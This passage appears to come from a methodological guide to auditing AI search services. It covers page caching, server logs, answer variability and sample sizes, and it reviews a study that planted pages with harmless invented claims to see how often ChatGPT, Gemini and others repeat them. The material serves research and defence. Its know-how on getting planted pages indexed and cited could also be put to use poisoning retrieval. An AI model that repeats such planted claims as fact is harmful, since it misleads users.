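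Website owners can ask for fresher copies with Cache-Control, a standard instruction that a server sends with each page to state how long others may reuse it or that they shouldn't store it at all. The team tried 19 settings, which made no difference to OpenAI or xAI, or to Anthropic until 15 October. From 17 October, Anthropic began fetching a new copy of pages marked "no-store" for every question. But one of the public counters carries the same mark, and Anthropic mostly answered from a copy of it that was more than ten days old.

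Anthropic's change came halfway through the study. If the team had tested Anthropic only in early October and OpenAI only in November, they would have mistaken a change over time for part of the difference between the two companies. Auditors comparing services should question them all on the same days and, in a long audit, repeat some of the first tests at the end.

### Errors that outlast the fault

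The services also stored errors. In another experiment, a page returned an error during the first question, and the team then repaired it and asked again. Anthropic never requested the repaired page during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours, and its answers still described the page as broken. OpenAI waited about 25 minutes before fetching the page again, and in 70 percent of those later trials its answer still reported the original error. xAI detected most repairs promptly, but it also sent no new request after a "404 not found" error.

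Control questions asked before publication can cause errors later if they include the page's future address. The service may look for the page, find nothing and keep reporting that nothing is there after the auditor has published it. The auditor should leave the address out of the early questions, or add a tag to it that the later questions won't use.

A short outage can cause a similar error. After a server error, OpenAI's fetcher retried several times, but Anthropic's usually made only one attempt. If a website is down for even a minute when Anthropic's fetcher requests a planted page, the page could therefore be missing from Claude's answers for the rest of the day, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that Claude had filtered it out as unreliable.

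### What a server log can prove

A server log records the time and address of each request, the name the visiting program gives, and the status code returned. An auditor can use the names to help distinguish indexing from fetching. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists Claude-SearchBot and PerplexityBot as search crawlers, and Claude-User and Perplexity-User as assistants' fetchers. A visit from a search crawler suggests that the page may soon enter an index. A visit from an assistant's fetcher, seconds after the auditor asks a question, suggests that the service found the page and tried to read it.

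The names in the log can be false, however. xAI's requests looked like ordinary visits from Safari or Chrome on a Mac and came from 7,774 different IP addresses, so searching the log for xAI's name would have found nothing. Its fetcher also sent a median of six requests per question, so an auditor who counted requests would think people had asked about the page six times as often as they had. Chen and colleagues avoided both problems by using the tags in the page addresses.

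A missing log entry proves little, because the system may have used a stored copy or a protection service may have blocked the request. Google's AI Overviews draw on Google's search index, so they may not visit the page when someone asks a question.

A log entry also doesn't prove that the page shaped the answer, as OpenAI's outdated answers show. A citation isn't proof either. When the team asked about 90 frequently updated homepages, xAI cited the page in nearly every answer, but in 46 percent of its answers it reported that it couldn't read the page. Only a marker in the answer shows that the page's content reached the answer. The log is still worth keeping because it can show whether that content came from a new download or a stored copy.

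Some free hosts don't give users a log of visits to their pages. Guerra and colleagues put 36 of their 56 pages on GitHub, so they couldn't tell whether any AI company's crawler had visited those 36.

### How far these results reach

The team's results are strongest where a service did the same thing in every trial, but there were often only three to six trials. A service that shared pages half the time would still share them in all of three trials about one time in eight. The results from the two websites agree, which makes such luck less likely for the main findings.

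Both websites were new and belonged to the researchers. Services may treat established domains differently, and the counters cover only a few of them. The API tests used one main model per company, including a small one from OpenAI. The team tested few very large pages because its total budget for API calls was about $400. The delays and percentages describe these products in autumn 2026 and will probably become outdated quickly.

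The test on homepages also shows how hard it is to recognise an old copy without codes. Anthropic's API reports when it fetched each page, and 65 percent of its answers came from copies more than an hour old. For the other companies, the team couldn't confidently tell an outdated answer from one that quoted the wrong part of the page. Most planted pages are ordinary prose, so auditors will have the same difficulty unless they add a code to each version.

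### An order for the checks

When a planted claim doesn't appear in an answer, an auditor can check the possible explanations in roughly the order in which the service processes a page. The early checks only involve reading records. The later ones make the service fetch the page, which may leave a stored copy, so the auditor should run them after finishing the main questions.

1. Look for the page in the index. Google's *URL Inspection tool* shows a site's owner whether Google has indexed a page, when it last crawled it and what it stored, and can test the live version for comparison. The status "URL is on Google" means only that the page is eligible to appear, so Google recommends searching for the address as well. To appear in AI Overviews, a page must also be eligible for a snippet (the short extract under a search result), and its site must be included in Google's generative AI features.

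None of this shows whether other companies have the page. Within 48 hours, Google indexed the pages that Guerra and colleagues had submitted or placed on an established site, but they saw AI companies' crawlers on that site only after ten days. Pages that they neither submitted nor placed there never appeared in an answer. An auditor who gives up after three days may have asked too early. OpenAI says changes to robots.txt take about 24 hours to affect search results.

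2. Look for signs of retrieval. Google began offering some site owners a report on its AI features on 3 June 2026, as it announced in Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). The help page, Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, explains that it counts how often users saw links to a site, by page, country, date and device. By August many more sites had the report, but it still didn't show what people had searched for, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026). Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* describes a similar record of citations in Copilot and Bing's AI summaries.

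A count above zero shows that the service showed the page to someone, though perhaps not in reply to the auditor's question. A zero is less informative, since an answer can use a page without linking to it. For other services, the auditor has to rely on server log entries from around the time of each question.

3. Ask about the address with a new tag. The question should ask for a code on the page. A correct answer shows that the service can read the current page. If the answer is wrong or reports an error, the auditor should check the file type, the scripts and any bot protection before blaming the model.

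4. Ask about the address without the tag. If the service gives the current code for the tagged address but an earlier code, or an old error, for the plain one, it is using an old copy. Waiting a day may be enough for OpenAI but too short for Anthropic.

5. Ask the original question again and include a tagged address. The service no longer has to find the page, and the third check has shown that it can read it. If the answer now disputes the planted claim, or repeatedly leaves it out although it answers the question directly, the model has probably rejected it. If the answer repeats the claim, the earlier silence probably came from the search, and the model deserves no credit for it.

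Giving the service the page's address doesn't fully reproduce an ordinary search. A model may be more likely to repeat a claim from a page the user chose, or less likely to repeat it from a single page than from one of ten results. If the claim appears only when the auditor supplies the address, the service can repeat it but may rarely find the page on its own.

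## Why the same question gets different answers

Even when a service can find and read a planted page, the page's claim may appear in one answer and be missing from the next. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put the same 651 questions about American home internet to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026, collecting 143,249 answers. They then ran the questions 13 more times over 11 days, this time also recording the services' searches. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice on the same day, the pages it cited overlapped by only 15 percent.

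This measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of pages that both answers cite by the number that at least one of them cites. If two answers cite three pages each and share one, they overlap by 20 percent, because they cite five different pages in total. ChatGPT cited about three pages per answer in these runs, so two answers typically shared one page or none.

### Chance inside the model

A language model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, and the software draws one at random. An early draw can decide the rest of the answer. For example, an answer that begins "There is no record of" is unlikely to go on to name a champion.

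A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable words, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Many APIs let an auditor set it, but the consumer apps don't. Setting it to zero removes variation that real users experience, so it is usually better to keep the default and ask several times. If a service repeats a claim in 30 percent of its answers, an auditor who asks once has a 70 percent chance of missing it.

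Answers can differ even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, an ordinary program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1. A company's servers process many people's requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the servers add the model's numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks.

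An auditor can't control who else is using the service, so they can only repeat the question and treat these differences as additional random variation. Otherwise, they may mistake one changed answer at temperature zero for proof that the company has changed its model.

### A new search for every answer

ChatGPT turned each of Chen and Koudas's questions into about four search queries. It wrote new queries every time, and those from two runs on the same day overlapped by 2.7 percent. Every page it cited came from its search results, so if a run's queries don't return a planted page, the answer can't cite it.

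The order of the results matters too. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions, in eight different orders. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60 percent of answers when it came first and 43 percent when it came last. For Gemini's model, position made almost no difference.

Another of their experiments helps separate the variation caused by searching from the variation caused by the model. They asked the models to rank six brands, then repeated the request in identical words. When ChatGPT's model worked from fixed descriptions of the brands, the two rankings put about 88 percent of pairs of brands in the same order. When it searched the web instead, that fell to 78 percent. Searching therefore added variation, but it wasn't the only cause, since the figure was only about 76 percent when the model had neither descriptions nor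 a search.

An auditor can do something similar by pasting the planted page's text into the question. Any variation that remains comes from the model.

The figures for home internet probably overstate how much answers vary for a question about an invented term, because the planted page has little or no competition.

### How the question is worded

On Google, the wording of a search can determine whether an AI answer appears. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 64.7 percent of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5 percent of the others. The two groups may also have differed in subject, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, an auditor who types "hot dog tech journalists" and sees no AI Overview can't tell from that whether Google would repeat the planted claim.

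Rewording a question may matter less once there is an answer. When Chen and Koudas reworded a question but kept the brand descriptions fixed, the rankings changed barely more than when they repeated the question unchanged.

Using the same wording every time is the easiest way to compare services or dates, but the result then applies only to that wording. For a broader claim, the auditor should write several versions in advance and assign them at random. If one service gets the short version and another gets the long one, the auditor can't tell whether the wording or the service caused a difference in the answers.

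### Changes over days and weeks

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, asked 32 questions in German on four topics through the web interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. The average overlap in cited sources from one day to the next was between 34 and 42 percent, depending on the topic. When they repeated the questions within 24 hours, it was between 32 and 43 percent. Most of the apparent day-to-day change was therefore ordinary variation between answers to the same question.

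Over several weeks, real changes in which pages get cited build up. Chen and Koudas divided their 90 days into two-week windows, counted how often each page was cited, and measured how much of the difference between pages on the same website carried over from one window to another. For ChatGPT, 40 percent of the difference remained after two weeks, but only 14 percent after ten weeks. For Gemini, the share fell from 47 to 29 percent.

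An auditor who edits a page in the meantime could mistake this drift for the effect of the edit, so it helps to also ask about unedited pages on the same days. Small changes are hard to interpret even over short periods. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that the confidence interval for a website's share of citations in OpenAI's SearchGPT was commonly 5 to 7 percentage points wide, so an apparent gain of 3 points may be noise.

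The model may also change during an audit. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that many updates happen silently, so a model can change while its name stays the same. Some APIs offer dated versions, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", which an auditor can keep using. The model behind a name ending in "latest" may change, and apps usually don't let users choose a dated version. Even with a dated version, the search results continue to change.

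When auditors can't hold a model fixed, they can ask the service the same small set of reference questions every day. If all the answers shift on the same date, an update is a likely cause.

### Who is asking

AI search services estimate a user's location from their internet address and may give local results. Xu and colleagues sent every search from one region, in Virginia, and limited their conclusions to what people in the United States see. Using one region makes the results easier to compare, but a planted page that fails in Virginia might succeed in Manchester. An auditor who wants to cover both places has to search from each and report the results separately.

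Audits also need to account for language. A question in German may lead to German searches, where a planted page in English is less likely to appear. If an auditor tests one service in English and another in German, the difference in results may have little to do with the services.

Memory can produce a false hit. Some chatbots carry information from earlier conversations into new ones, so an auditor who has discussed a planted page may later get the marker back without any search. The simplest protection is a new conversation with memory off. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, which keeps a conversation out of ChatGPT's memory, for most of its app tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) ran its tests without logging in. With these precautions, the results describe a user with no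 history, unlike many regular users.

Companies also test different versions of a product on different groups of users. Outsiders can't see which group an account is in, so an auditor with one account might describe a version that few other people have. Spreading the questions over several accounts reduces this risk.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) checked for differences between accounts by putting 200 questions from a test of social bias to each of three accounts per provider. For the Claude and Gemini models they tested, accuracy differed between accounts by no more than 1.2 percentage points. For ChatGPT it ranged from 90.7 to 93.9 percent, which could be due to chance. This suggests little difference between those accounts on those questions, but it doesn't rule out experiments with web search, because the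 team had switched search off for ChatGPT and Claude.

### Twin accounts

Researchers faced a similar problem with ordinary web search. Two people might see different Google results because Google had personalised the results, its index had just changed, their requests had gone to different data centres, or one of them was in an experiment. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues found a way to separate personalisation from the other causes.

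The researchers recruited 200 people with Google accounts and had each person's browser run 80 searches through the researchers' server. For each search, two new accounts with almost no history sent Google the same search at the same moment, so any difference between those two accounts' results was noise. The researchers measured how often a person's results differed from a new account's and subtracted how often the two new accounts' results differed from each other. That left 11.7 percentage points for Google. In the extended version, which added 100 people with Bing accounts, it was 15.8 points for Bing.

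To find out what caused the personalisation, the team created accounts that differed in only one feature. To test gender, for example, they used a male account, an account marked "other", and a female account with an identical twin. Only the user's location and whether they were logged in made a measurable difference, while age, gender, browser and search history did not.

The team's precautions are still useful. Google's results for one search could depend on another made within the previous ten minutes, so the team waited 11 minutes between searches. For example, a search from Boston for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters also returned its shops in Hawaii if it followed a search for "hawaii". The team also found that 9 of 22 machines rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia received British results, apparently because Google had misjudged the machines' location. An auditor should check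 which location a service assumes instead of relying on the machine's address.

A weakness of the 11.7 figure is that the participants' searches reached Google unencrypted, while the twins' searches were encrypted. In a pilot test, this difference alone reduced the overlap between results from 0.998 to 0.95, so it may account for part of the 11.7 points. But Google also switched off some personalisation for unencrypted searches, which would make the figure too low.

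These numbers describe search engines in 2012 and 2013, not AI search today. The biggest change for an auditor is how much results vary between identical searches. In the pilot, two identical browsers got almost exactly the same set of Google results, but two ChatGPT answers to the same question may have no source in common.

### A worked example with made-up figures

Subtracting the twins' disagreement works well when twins rarely disagree, but it can fail when AI answers are noisy. Suppose a marker appears in half of the answers given to ordinary accounts and in every answer given to accounts with a certain history. Two ordinary accounts will disagree on half the questions, meaning that only one of their answers has the marker. An account with the history will also disagree with an ordinary account on half the questions, so the subtraction gives zero even though the history has doubled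 the uptake.

The auditor can avoid this by using twin accounts on both sides and comparing how often their answers use the planted pages, as well as how often the answers disagree. For example, an auditor might publish 100 pages about invented races to test whether ChatGPT uses them more often for people who run. Two accounts have a month of questions about running in their history, and two have no history. All four have the same subscription, settings and location, with memory switched on. The auditor asks one question about each race from all four accounts at the same moment, in new conversations. Asking at the same moment also makes it likely that ChatGPT retrieves the same stored copy of a page for all four.

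The made-up results are as follows.

| Accounts compared | Questions on which only one answer has the marker |
|---|---|
| The two runners | 50 of 100 |
| The two without a history | 42 of 100 |
| A runner and an account without a history, on average | 50 of 100 |

Twin accounts of the same kind disagree on 46 percent of questions on average, and accounts of different kinds disagree on half, an excess of only 4 percentage points. An auditor with only one account of each kind would see just the second figure and might report that ChatGPT personalises half its answers.

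Suppose the marker appears in 51 and 49 of the runners' answers, and in 29 and 31 of the other accounts' answers. Average uptake is then 50 percent for runners and 30 percent for the others. This 20-point gap is ten times the gap between either pair of twins, and it is the result to report. The two calculations are consistent because, if every question has the same chance of producing a hit and the answers are independent, the excess disagreement is the square of the difference in uptake. A difference as large as 20 points therefore produces an excess of only 4 points (0.2² = 0.04).

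Four accounts is still a very small sample. If OpenAI had put only the two runners' accounts into one of its experiments, the auditor would mistake the experiment's effect for the effect of the runners' history. Repeating the test with more pairs of accounts would make this mistake less likely.

### The app and the API

Most large tests use an API because a program can send thousands of questions through it cheaply. Ordinary users ask their questions in the app, which may add hidden instructions, memory and other features. Twin comparisons can show how much this changes the answers.

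Pu and colleagues put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.4 three times through the ChatGPT app and three times through the API, with web search on. Repeated answers from the same product shared 17 to 18 percent of their cited pages, while app and API answers shared 10.9 percent. Most of the difference in cited pages between app and API answers was therefore noise between runs, but about 7 percentage points came from the change of product.

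The medical content differed much less. The diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that the answers added overlapped by about 62 percent within a product and 59 percent between products. Variation between answers is a bigger problem for an auditor looking for a marker than for one studying general advice, because a marker depends on one particular page.

Encarnación and colleagues asked 401 questions from two tests of bias and safety, three times each through the app and the API, with search on and off. In the least consistent of these four conditions, the three answers did not agree on 21 percent of the questions. With search off, the app was less accurate than the API on both tests, but with search on, it was more accurate on one of them. An auditor therefore can't convert API results into app results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

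Access to the companies' hidden instructions might not solve the problem either. Across seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, Wang and colleagues found that the API was on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the apps and slightly more consistent. When they added publicly circulated copies of the apps' instructions to the API questions, the API's consistency fell close to the apps' level, but the gap in accuracy hardly changed. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the team couldn't confirm that the app and the API were running exactly the same model.

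Chen and Koudas collected their answers through APIs, using small models for ChatGPT and Gemini, so their 15 percent overlap doesn't apply to the apps. But the instability also occurs outside APIs. Schulte and colleagues used ChatGPT's web interface and found an overlap of 23 percent within 24 hours, even after excluding answers without links.

An auditor who wants to say what users see has to send at least some of the questions through the app. This is slow, and the company's terms may forbid automated use. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. A reasonable compromise is to send all the questions through the API and a random sample of them through the app at the same times. If uptake differs more between the two than between repeated runs of either one, the auditor should report the app's rate separately and not present the API's rate as what the public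 sees.

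## How many pages and how many questions are enough

Asking a service about one planted page a hundred times shows how often it repeats that page, but not how often it repeats planted pages in general, because all hundred answers depend on the same topic, text and place in the index.

Uptake can vary widely between pages, even on the same website. In the data-void study by Guerra and colleagues, the team collected nine answers about each of two pages on one established website. A page claiming that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine. A page claiming that infrared transfer between phones was coming back appeared in none. An auditor who had published only the first page would have reported 100 percent uptake, and one who had published only the second would have reported zero. Asking another thousand questions would probably not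 have brought the two figures much closer.

Answers about the same page resemble one another, which statisticians call clustering. Counting such answers as independent is a mistake known as pseudoreplication, a term that *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, takes from the ecologist Hurlbert. The BBC test sampled only one page, no matter how many people asked about the hot-dog championship.

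### Variance between pages and within them

Suppose an auditor publishes m pages and collects r answers about each. If the auditor could repeat the whole audit with new pages, the estimated uptake rate would come out a little differently each time. Its variance, a measure of that spread, is

B/m + W/(m × r)

B is the between-page variance, which is large when some pages appear in nearly every answer and others in almost none. W is the within-page variance, which is large when the same page appears in some answers but not others. Each page's observed rate is its true rate plus random error. Averaging over r answers per page divides the variance of that error, W, by r, and averaging over m pages divides the sum of B and W/r by m.

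More questions increase r, which reduces W/(m × r) but not B/m, so they help little once W/(m × r) is small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for tests of language models, with test questions in place of pages. In its example, the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Asking each question twice instead of once then reduces the variance by a third, and asking it four times halves the variance. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

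Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a model's score varied between draws of 100 school maths problems built from templates. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates, with ten versions of each. With ten templates, a standard 95 percent confidence interval that treated all the problems as independent contained the true score only about half the time.

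The damage depends on how alike the members of a cluster are. Templates explained about three-quarters of the variance in those maths results, but in a coding test that Qiu also examined, the source of a task typically explained only about 3 percent. Forty tasks from two sources therefore gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. An auditor can't know in advance which case a set of planted pages will resemble, so it is worth running a small pilot or using another study's results.

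Medical trials can face the same limit. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a planned trial of support for breastfeeding mothers with 20 teams of midwives in each group. If women under the same team were as alike as some earlier trials had suggested, the trial could reliably detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40 to 52 percent, but no number of women per team would let it reliably detect a rise to 50 percent.

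### The data-void study as an audit

In October 2026, Guerra and colleagues published the most thorough planted-content audit so far. They began with 90 draft claims in business, health, law, politics and technology, designed to fit five kinds of data void. Team members who hadn't written the drafts checked that each claim fitted its category, was harmless and covered a topic on which little had been published. After three long meetings, the team kept 56 claims and turned each into a single page of 700 to 1,000 words.

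The team divided the pages among three levels of visibility. It put 20 on a website more than six years old, 21 on new GitHub sites that it submitted to Google, and the remaining 15 on new GitHub sites that it left for search engines to find.

The team then wrote neutral, excited and sceptical versions of a short question about each page. It put all three to ChatGPT through the web interface, and to Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro through their APIs. With 56 pages, three services and three tones, the team collected 504 answers, all 25 days after the pages went up. The study cost $1,080, not counting the team's time.

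Planted content appeared in 156 answers, or 31 percent. Of these, 144 cited the page, five used it without a link and seven only listed it. The question's tone made little difference. Uptake was 34 percent for excited questions, 31 percent for neutral ones and 28 percent for sceptical ones.

Of the 149 answers that cited or used the content, only 40 (26.8 percent) included any warning or expression of doubt. The question's tone seemed to matter more here. Warnings appeared in 16 percent of these answers when the question was neutral and 41 percent when it was sceptical. But the 149 answers concern only 33 pages, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

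The team cut its 90 drafts to 56 by dropping those for which too much reliable material turned up, which makes sense in a study of data voids. The 31 percent is therefore a rate for data voids, not for false claims in general.

The overall rate also depends on how many pages the team put at each level of visibility. Uptake was 56 percent for the established site, 29 percent for the new sites submitted to Google and zero for the rest. If half the pages had been in the last group and the others had been split evenly between the first two, the overall rate would have been 21 percent, even if the services had behaved the same way. The three separate rates are therefore more useful than the average, which reflects a mix of pages specific to the study.

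### What 504 answers are worth

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance in answers that lies between pages. It is zero if answers about the same page are no more alike than answers about different pages, and one if answers about the same page are always identical. To convert clustered answers into an equivalent number of independent ones, researchers usually divide the total number of answers by 1 + (r − 1) × the intraclass correlation, where r is the number of answers per page.

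Guerra and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.366. With nine answers per page, dividing the 504 answers by 1 + 8 × 0.366, or about 3.9, gives an effective sample size of roughly 128 independent answers.

This figure is approximate because 0.366 is the correlation between continuous hidden scores that a model assumes lie behind the yes-or-no results. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* (Martin, Girling and colleagues, 2016) warns against using such a correlation directly in this calculation. The 0.366 also excludes differences that the model attributes to visibility, subject and other factors.

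The paper lists the results for every page, which allows a direct check. The rates for the 56 pages have a standard deviation of 33 points. Dividing by the square root of 56 gives a standard error, the typical error of the overall rate, of about 4.5 points. Independent answers would have given 2.1 points. On this reckoning, the 504 answers are worth about 108 independent ones, and a 95 percent interval for the uptake rate runs from about 22 to 40 percent. Treating all the answers as independent would give a misleadingly narrow 27 to 35. (The correct interval is somewhat narrower than 22 to 40 if one regards the mix of websites as fixed.)

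From the same results, B is about 0.098 and W is about 0.118. Putting these values into the formula shows what other ways of collecting 504 answers would have achieved.

| Pages | Answers per page | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 504 | 31 |
| 8 | 63 | 11 |
| 56 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 168 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 504 | 1 | 2.1 |

With 56 pages, an unlimited number of questions would reduce the standard error only from 4.5 to 4.2 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a popular multiple-choice test. Differences between test questions caused about 80 percent of the variance, and using the budget for more questions and wordings, instead of asking everything three times, roughly halved the error.

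Collecting nine answers per page helped the study compare services and tones much more than it helped estimate the overall rate. Every service answered questions about the same pages, so a page that was easy for all of them to find raised all their rates together and had little effect on the differences between them. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because they make small differences easier to detect without requiring more data.

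Whether B/m matters depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes a system's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. For a claim about only these 56 pages, the between-page part disappears and the standard error is only about 1.5 points, but hardly anyone is interested in just those pages.

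### Choosing the numbers

An auditor who expects pages to vary as much as these did can use the same B and W to plan. An interval of plus or minus 10 points takes about 83 pages with one answer per page, 53 with three, or 43 with nine. Fewer than 38 pages would not be enough, however many questions the auditor asked. Halving the interval to plus or minus 5 points takes four times as many pages.

The most efficient combination of pages and answers depends on how much work a page takes compared with an answer. In the standard formula, the best number of answers per page is √[(work per page ÷ work per answer) × (W ÷ B)]. If a page takes 20 times as much work as an answer, that comes to about five answers per page, and if it takes 100 times as much, about eleven. The risk to people who may come across a page should be counted along with the work, which is a reason to publish fewer pages and accept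 a wider interval.

These are totals for one rate. An auditor who wants separate rates for established and new websites needs enough pages on each.

Small samples also need wider intervals than the textbook formula gives. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the standard method for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. According to *GYROval*, the usual corrections for clustering work poorly with fewer than about 50 clusters, and with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5 percent false-positive rate may have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. The data-void study had 56 pages in total, close to the 50-cluster threshold, but many of its comparisons were well below it, with only 10 to 21 pages in some groups.

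Asking the same question many times is still the right approach when the claim concerns a single page, such as whether ChatGPT usually or only occasionally repeats what the page says. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of lists recommended by AI search services, found that the number of repeats needed depends on what the auditor wants to know. For example, finding the item that a service most often puts first is hard mainly when the two leading items are close.

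### What zero hits can show

None of the 135 answers about low-visibility pages contained planted content, but the true rate may not be zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues gave surgeons a rule for similar cases. After n operations without a particular complication, its risk could still be as high as 3/n. By the same rule, the true rate of planted content in answers about low-visibility pages could be as high as 2.2 percent.

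But the rule assumes independent trials, and these answers concern only 15 pages. If a page isn't in a service's index, every answer about it will fail for the same reason. It is safer to treat each page as one trial. The rule is too rough for fewer than about 30 trials, but the limit can be calculated directly. If 18 percent of such pages got into answers, 15 failures in a row would happen only about 5 percent of the time, since 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05. The data are therefore compatible with a rate of nearly one in five, which is much higher than one in fifty.

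Even 15 may overstate the number of independent tests, because the pages went up at about the same time on the same hosting service. If search engines were slow to crawl new GitHub sites that month, all 15 would have failed together. A search engine might also have found some of them on day 40.

The zeros also complicate the team's main analysis, a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a page or question multiplies the odds of a hit (hits divided by misses). A group with no hits has odds of zero, and ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate for it. Guerra and colleagues used a Bayesian version, in which starting assumptions about plausible effects keep the estimate finite. They estimated the odds for low-visibility pages at 0.02 times the average across the three levels, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.03. The lower end of this narrow interval must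 come largely from the assumptions and the method of approximation, because 15 pages without a hit are just as compatible with a far smaller multiplier.

The method seems to understate uncertainty elsewhere too. The model estimates a large variance between pages, which alone should give the baseline a margin of at least 0.36 in log-odds, but the reported margin is 0.26. The team notes that its estimates can be sensitive to how the uncertainty is calculated. The gap in uptake between the established site and the undiscovered ones is large enough to remain with wider margins, but some of the finer comparisons may not hold.

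### Did the services really not differ?

Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the three services and concluded that users could not reliably protect themselves by switching. Overall uptake was 33 percent for Gemini and 30 percent for both ChatGPT and Sonar Pro. The results are very different when the answers are divided by website.

| Service | Established site | New sites submitted to Google | Both |
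|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 47 of 60 (78%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 56 of 123 (46%) |
| ChatGPT | 23 of 60 (38%) | 27 of 63 (43%) | 50 of 123 (41%) |
| Sonar Pro | 31 of 60 (52%) | 19 of 63 (30%) | 50 of 123 (41%) |

Gemini was twice as likely as ChatGPT to use a page on the established site, but only a third as likely to use one on the new sites. These differences roughly cancel out because the study had almost equal numbers of each kind of page. If it had used 30 pages on the established site and 11 on the new ones, the same behaviour would have given Gemini an average of 61 percent and ChatGPT 40 percent, and the study might well have reported that Gemini was more vulnerable.

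When a page moved from the established site to a new one, Gemini's odds of a hit fell about 22-fold, while ChatGPT's rose slightly. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the website depends on the service. The team's regression had no interaction term, so it multiplied the odds by the same number for every service.

The gap between Gemini and ChatGPT changes by 69 percentage points from one kind of site to the other, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In the worst case, where the answers about each page are as alike, and the pages as different from each other, as the totals allow, the standard error is about 30 points, less than half the change. But this comparison stood out only after the results were in, so someone should confirm it with new pages.

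All 20 high-visibility pages were on one website, and the 21 others shared three domains. The study therefore sampled only one established site, and Gemini's 78 percent may reflect how Google treats that particular site. Adding more pages on the same site could not settle this, just as asking more questions can't make up for having too few pages.

Besides reporting no significant difference between the services, the team ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference of a stated size. These ruled out any service's odds of repeating a planted page being more than double or less than half the average of the three. Two services could still differ fourfold in their odds, with one at half the average and the other at double. With an average uptake of 31 percent, one service could repeat 18 percent of planted pages and another 47 percent. The tests also used the model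 without the interaction, so they can't rule out large differences on a particular kind of site.

The team also gave 46 of its 56 pages a set of features thought to attract citations and left them out of the other ten. It found no difference in uptake, but ten pages is a small comparison group. This split gives a standard error about 30 percent larger than an even split would. The team chose it to keep most pages available for its other comparisons, and it acknowledges that even an even split of 56 pages would miss small effects.

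### Choosing the day

The 504 answers come from a single day. The team questioned the services daily and checked what share of the 56 topics kept the same status (cited, listed or absent) from one run to the next. When all three services passed 80 percent, it used that day's answers. ChatGPT and Gemini each reached 85.7 percent, and Sonar Pro reached 82.1 percent.

The rule is much better than picking the day with the most hits, because it doesn't depend on whether uptake is high or low, and the team set the threshold in advance. But the 15 low-visibility pages made 80 percent easier to reach. They were absent from every answer on the chosen day, and presumably on the day before, so they counted as stable. Without them, the figures would be about 80 percent for ChatGPT and Gemini, and Sonar Pro would have missed the threshold at 76 percent.

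The length of the comparison window also matters, because a topic has fewer chances to change in two days than in five. Only 66 to 77 percent of topics kept the same status throughout the last five days. The team notes that stability rose as the window narrowed, but this would happen even if the answers never settled down. The rule therefore doesn't show that uptake had levelled off by day 25.

An auditor could instead name the date before publishing the pages, or average the results over a week chosen in advance. Averaging reduces the within-page variance and prevents one unusual day from deciding the result. It doesn't increase the number of pages, so B/m stays the same.

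### Deciding before looking

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data, so that readers can tell a prediction from an explanation found afterwards. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that AI experiments badly need it because researchers have so many choices in designing them. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to lean towards a number one has just seen. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

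On her proposed form, researchers list the exact model versions, the full wording of every question, the rules for discarding answers, and how many wordings and models they tried beforehand. The plan for a planted-content audit should also include the number of pages, how the auditor will choose their topics and websites, the dates, what counts as a hit, and how the auditor will treat pages that never get indexed.

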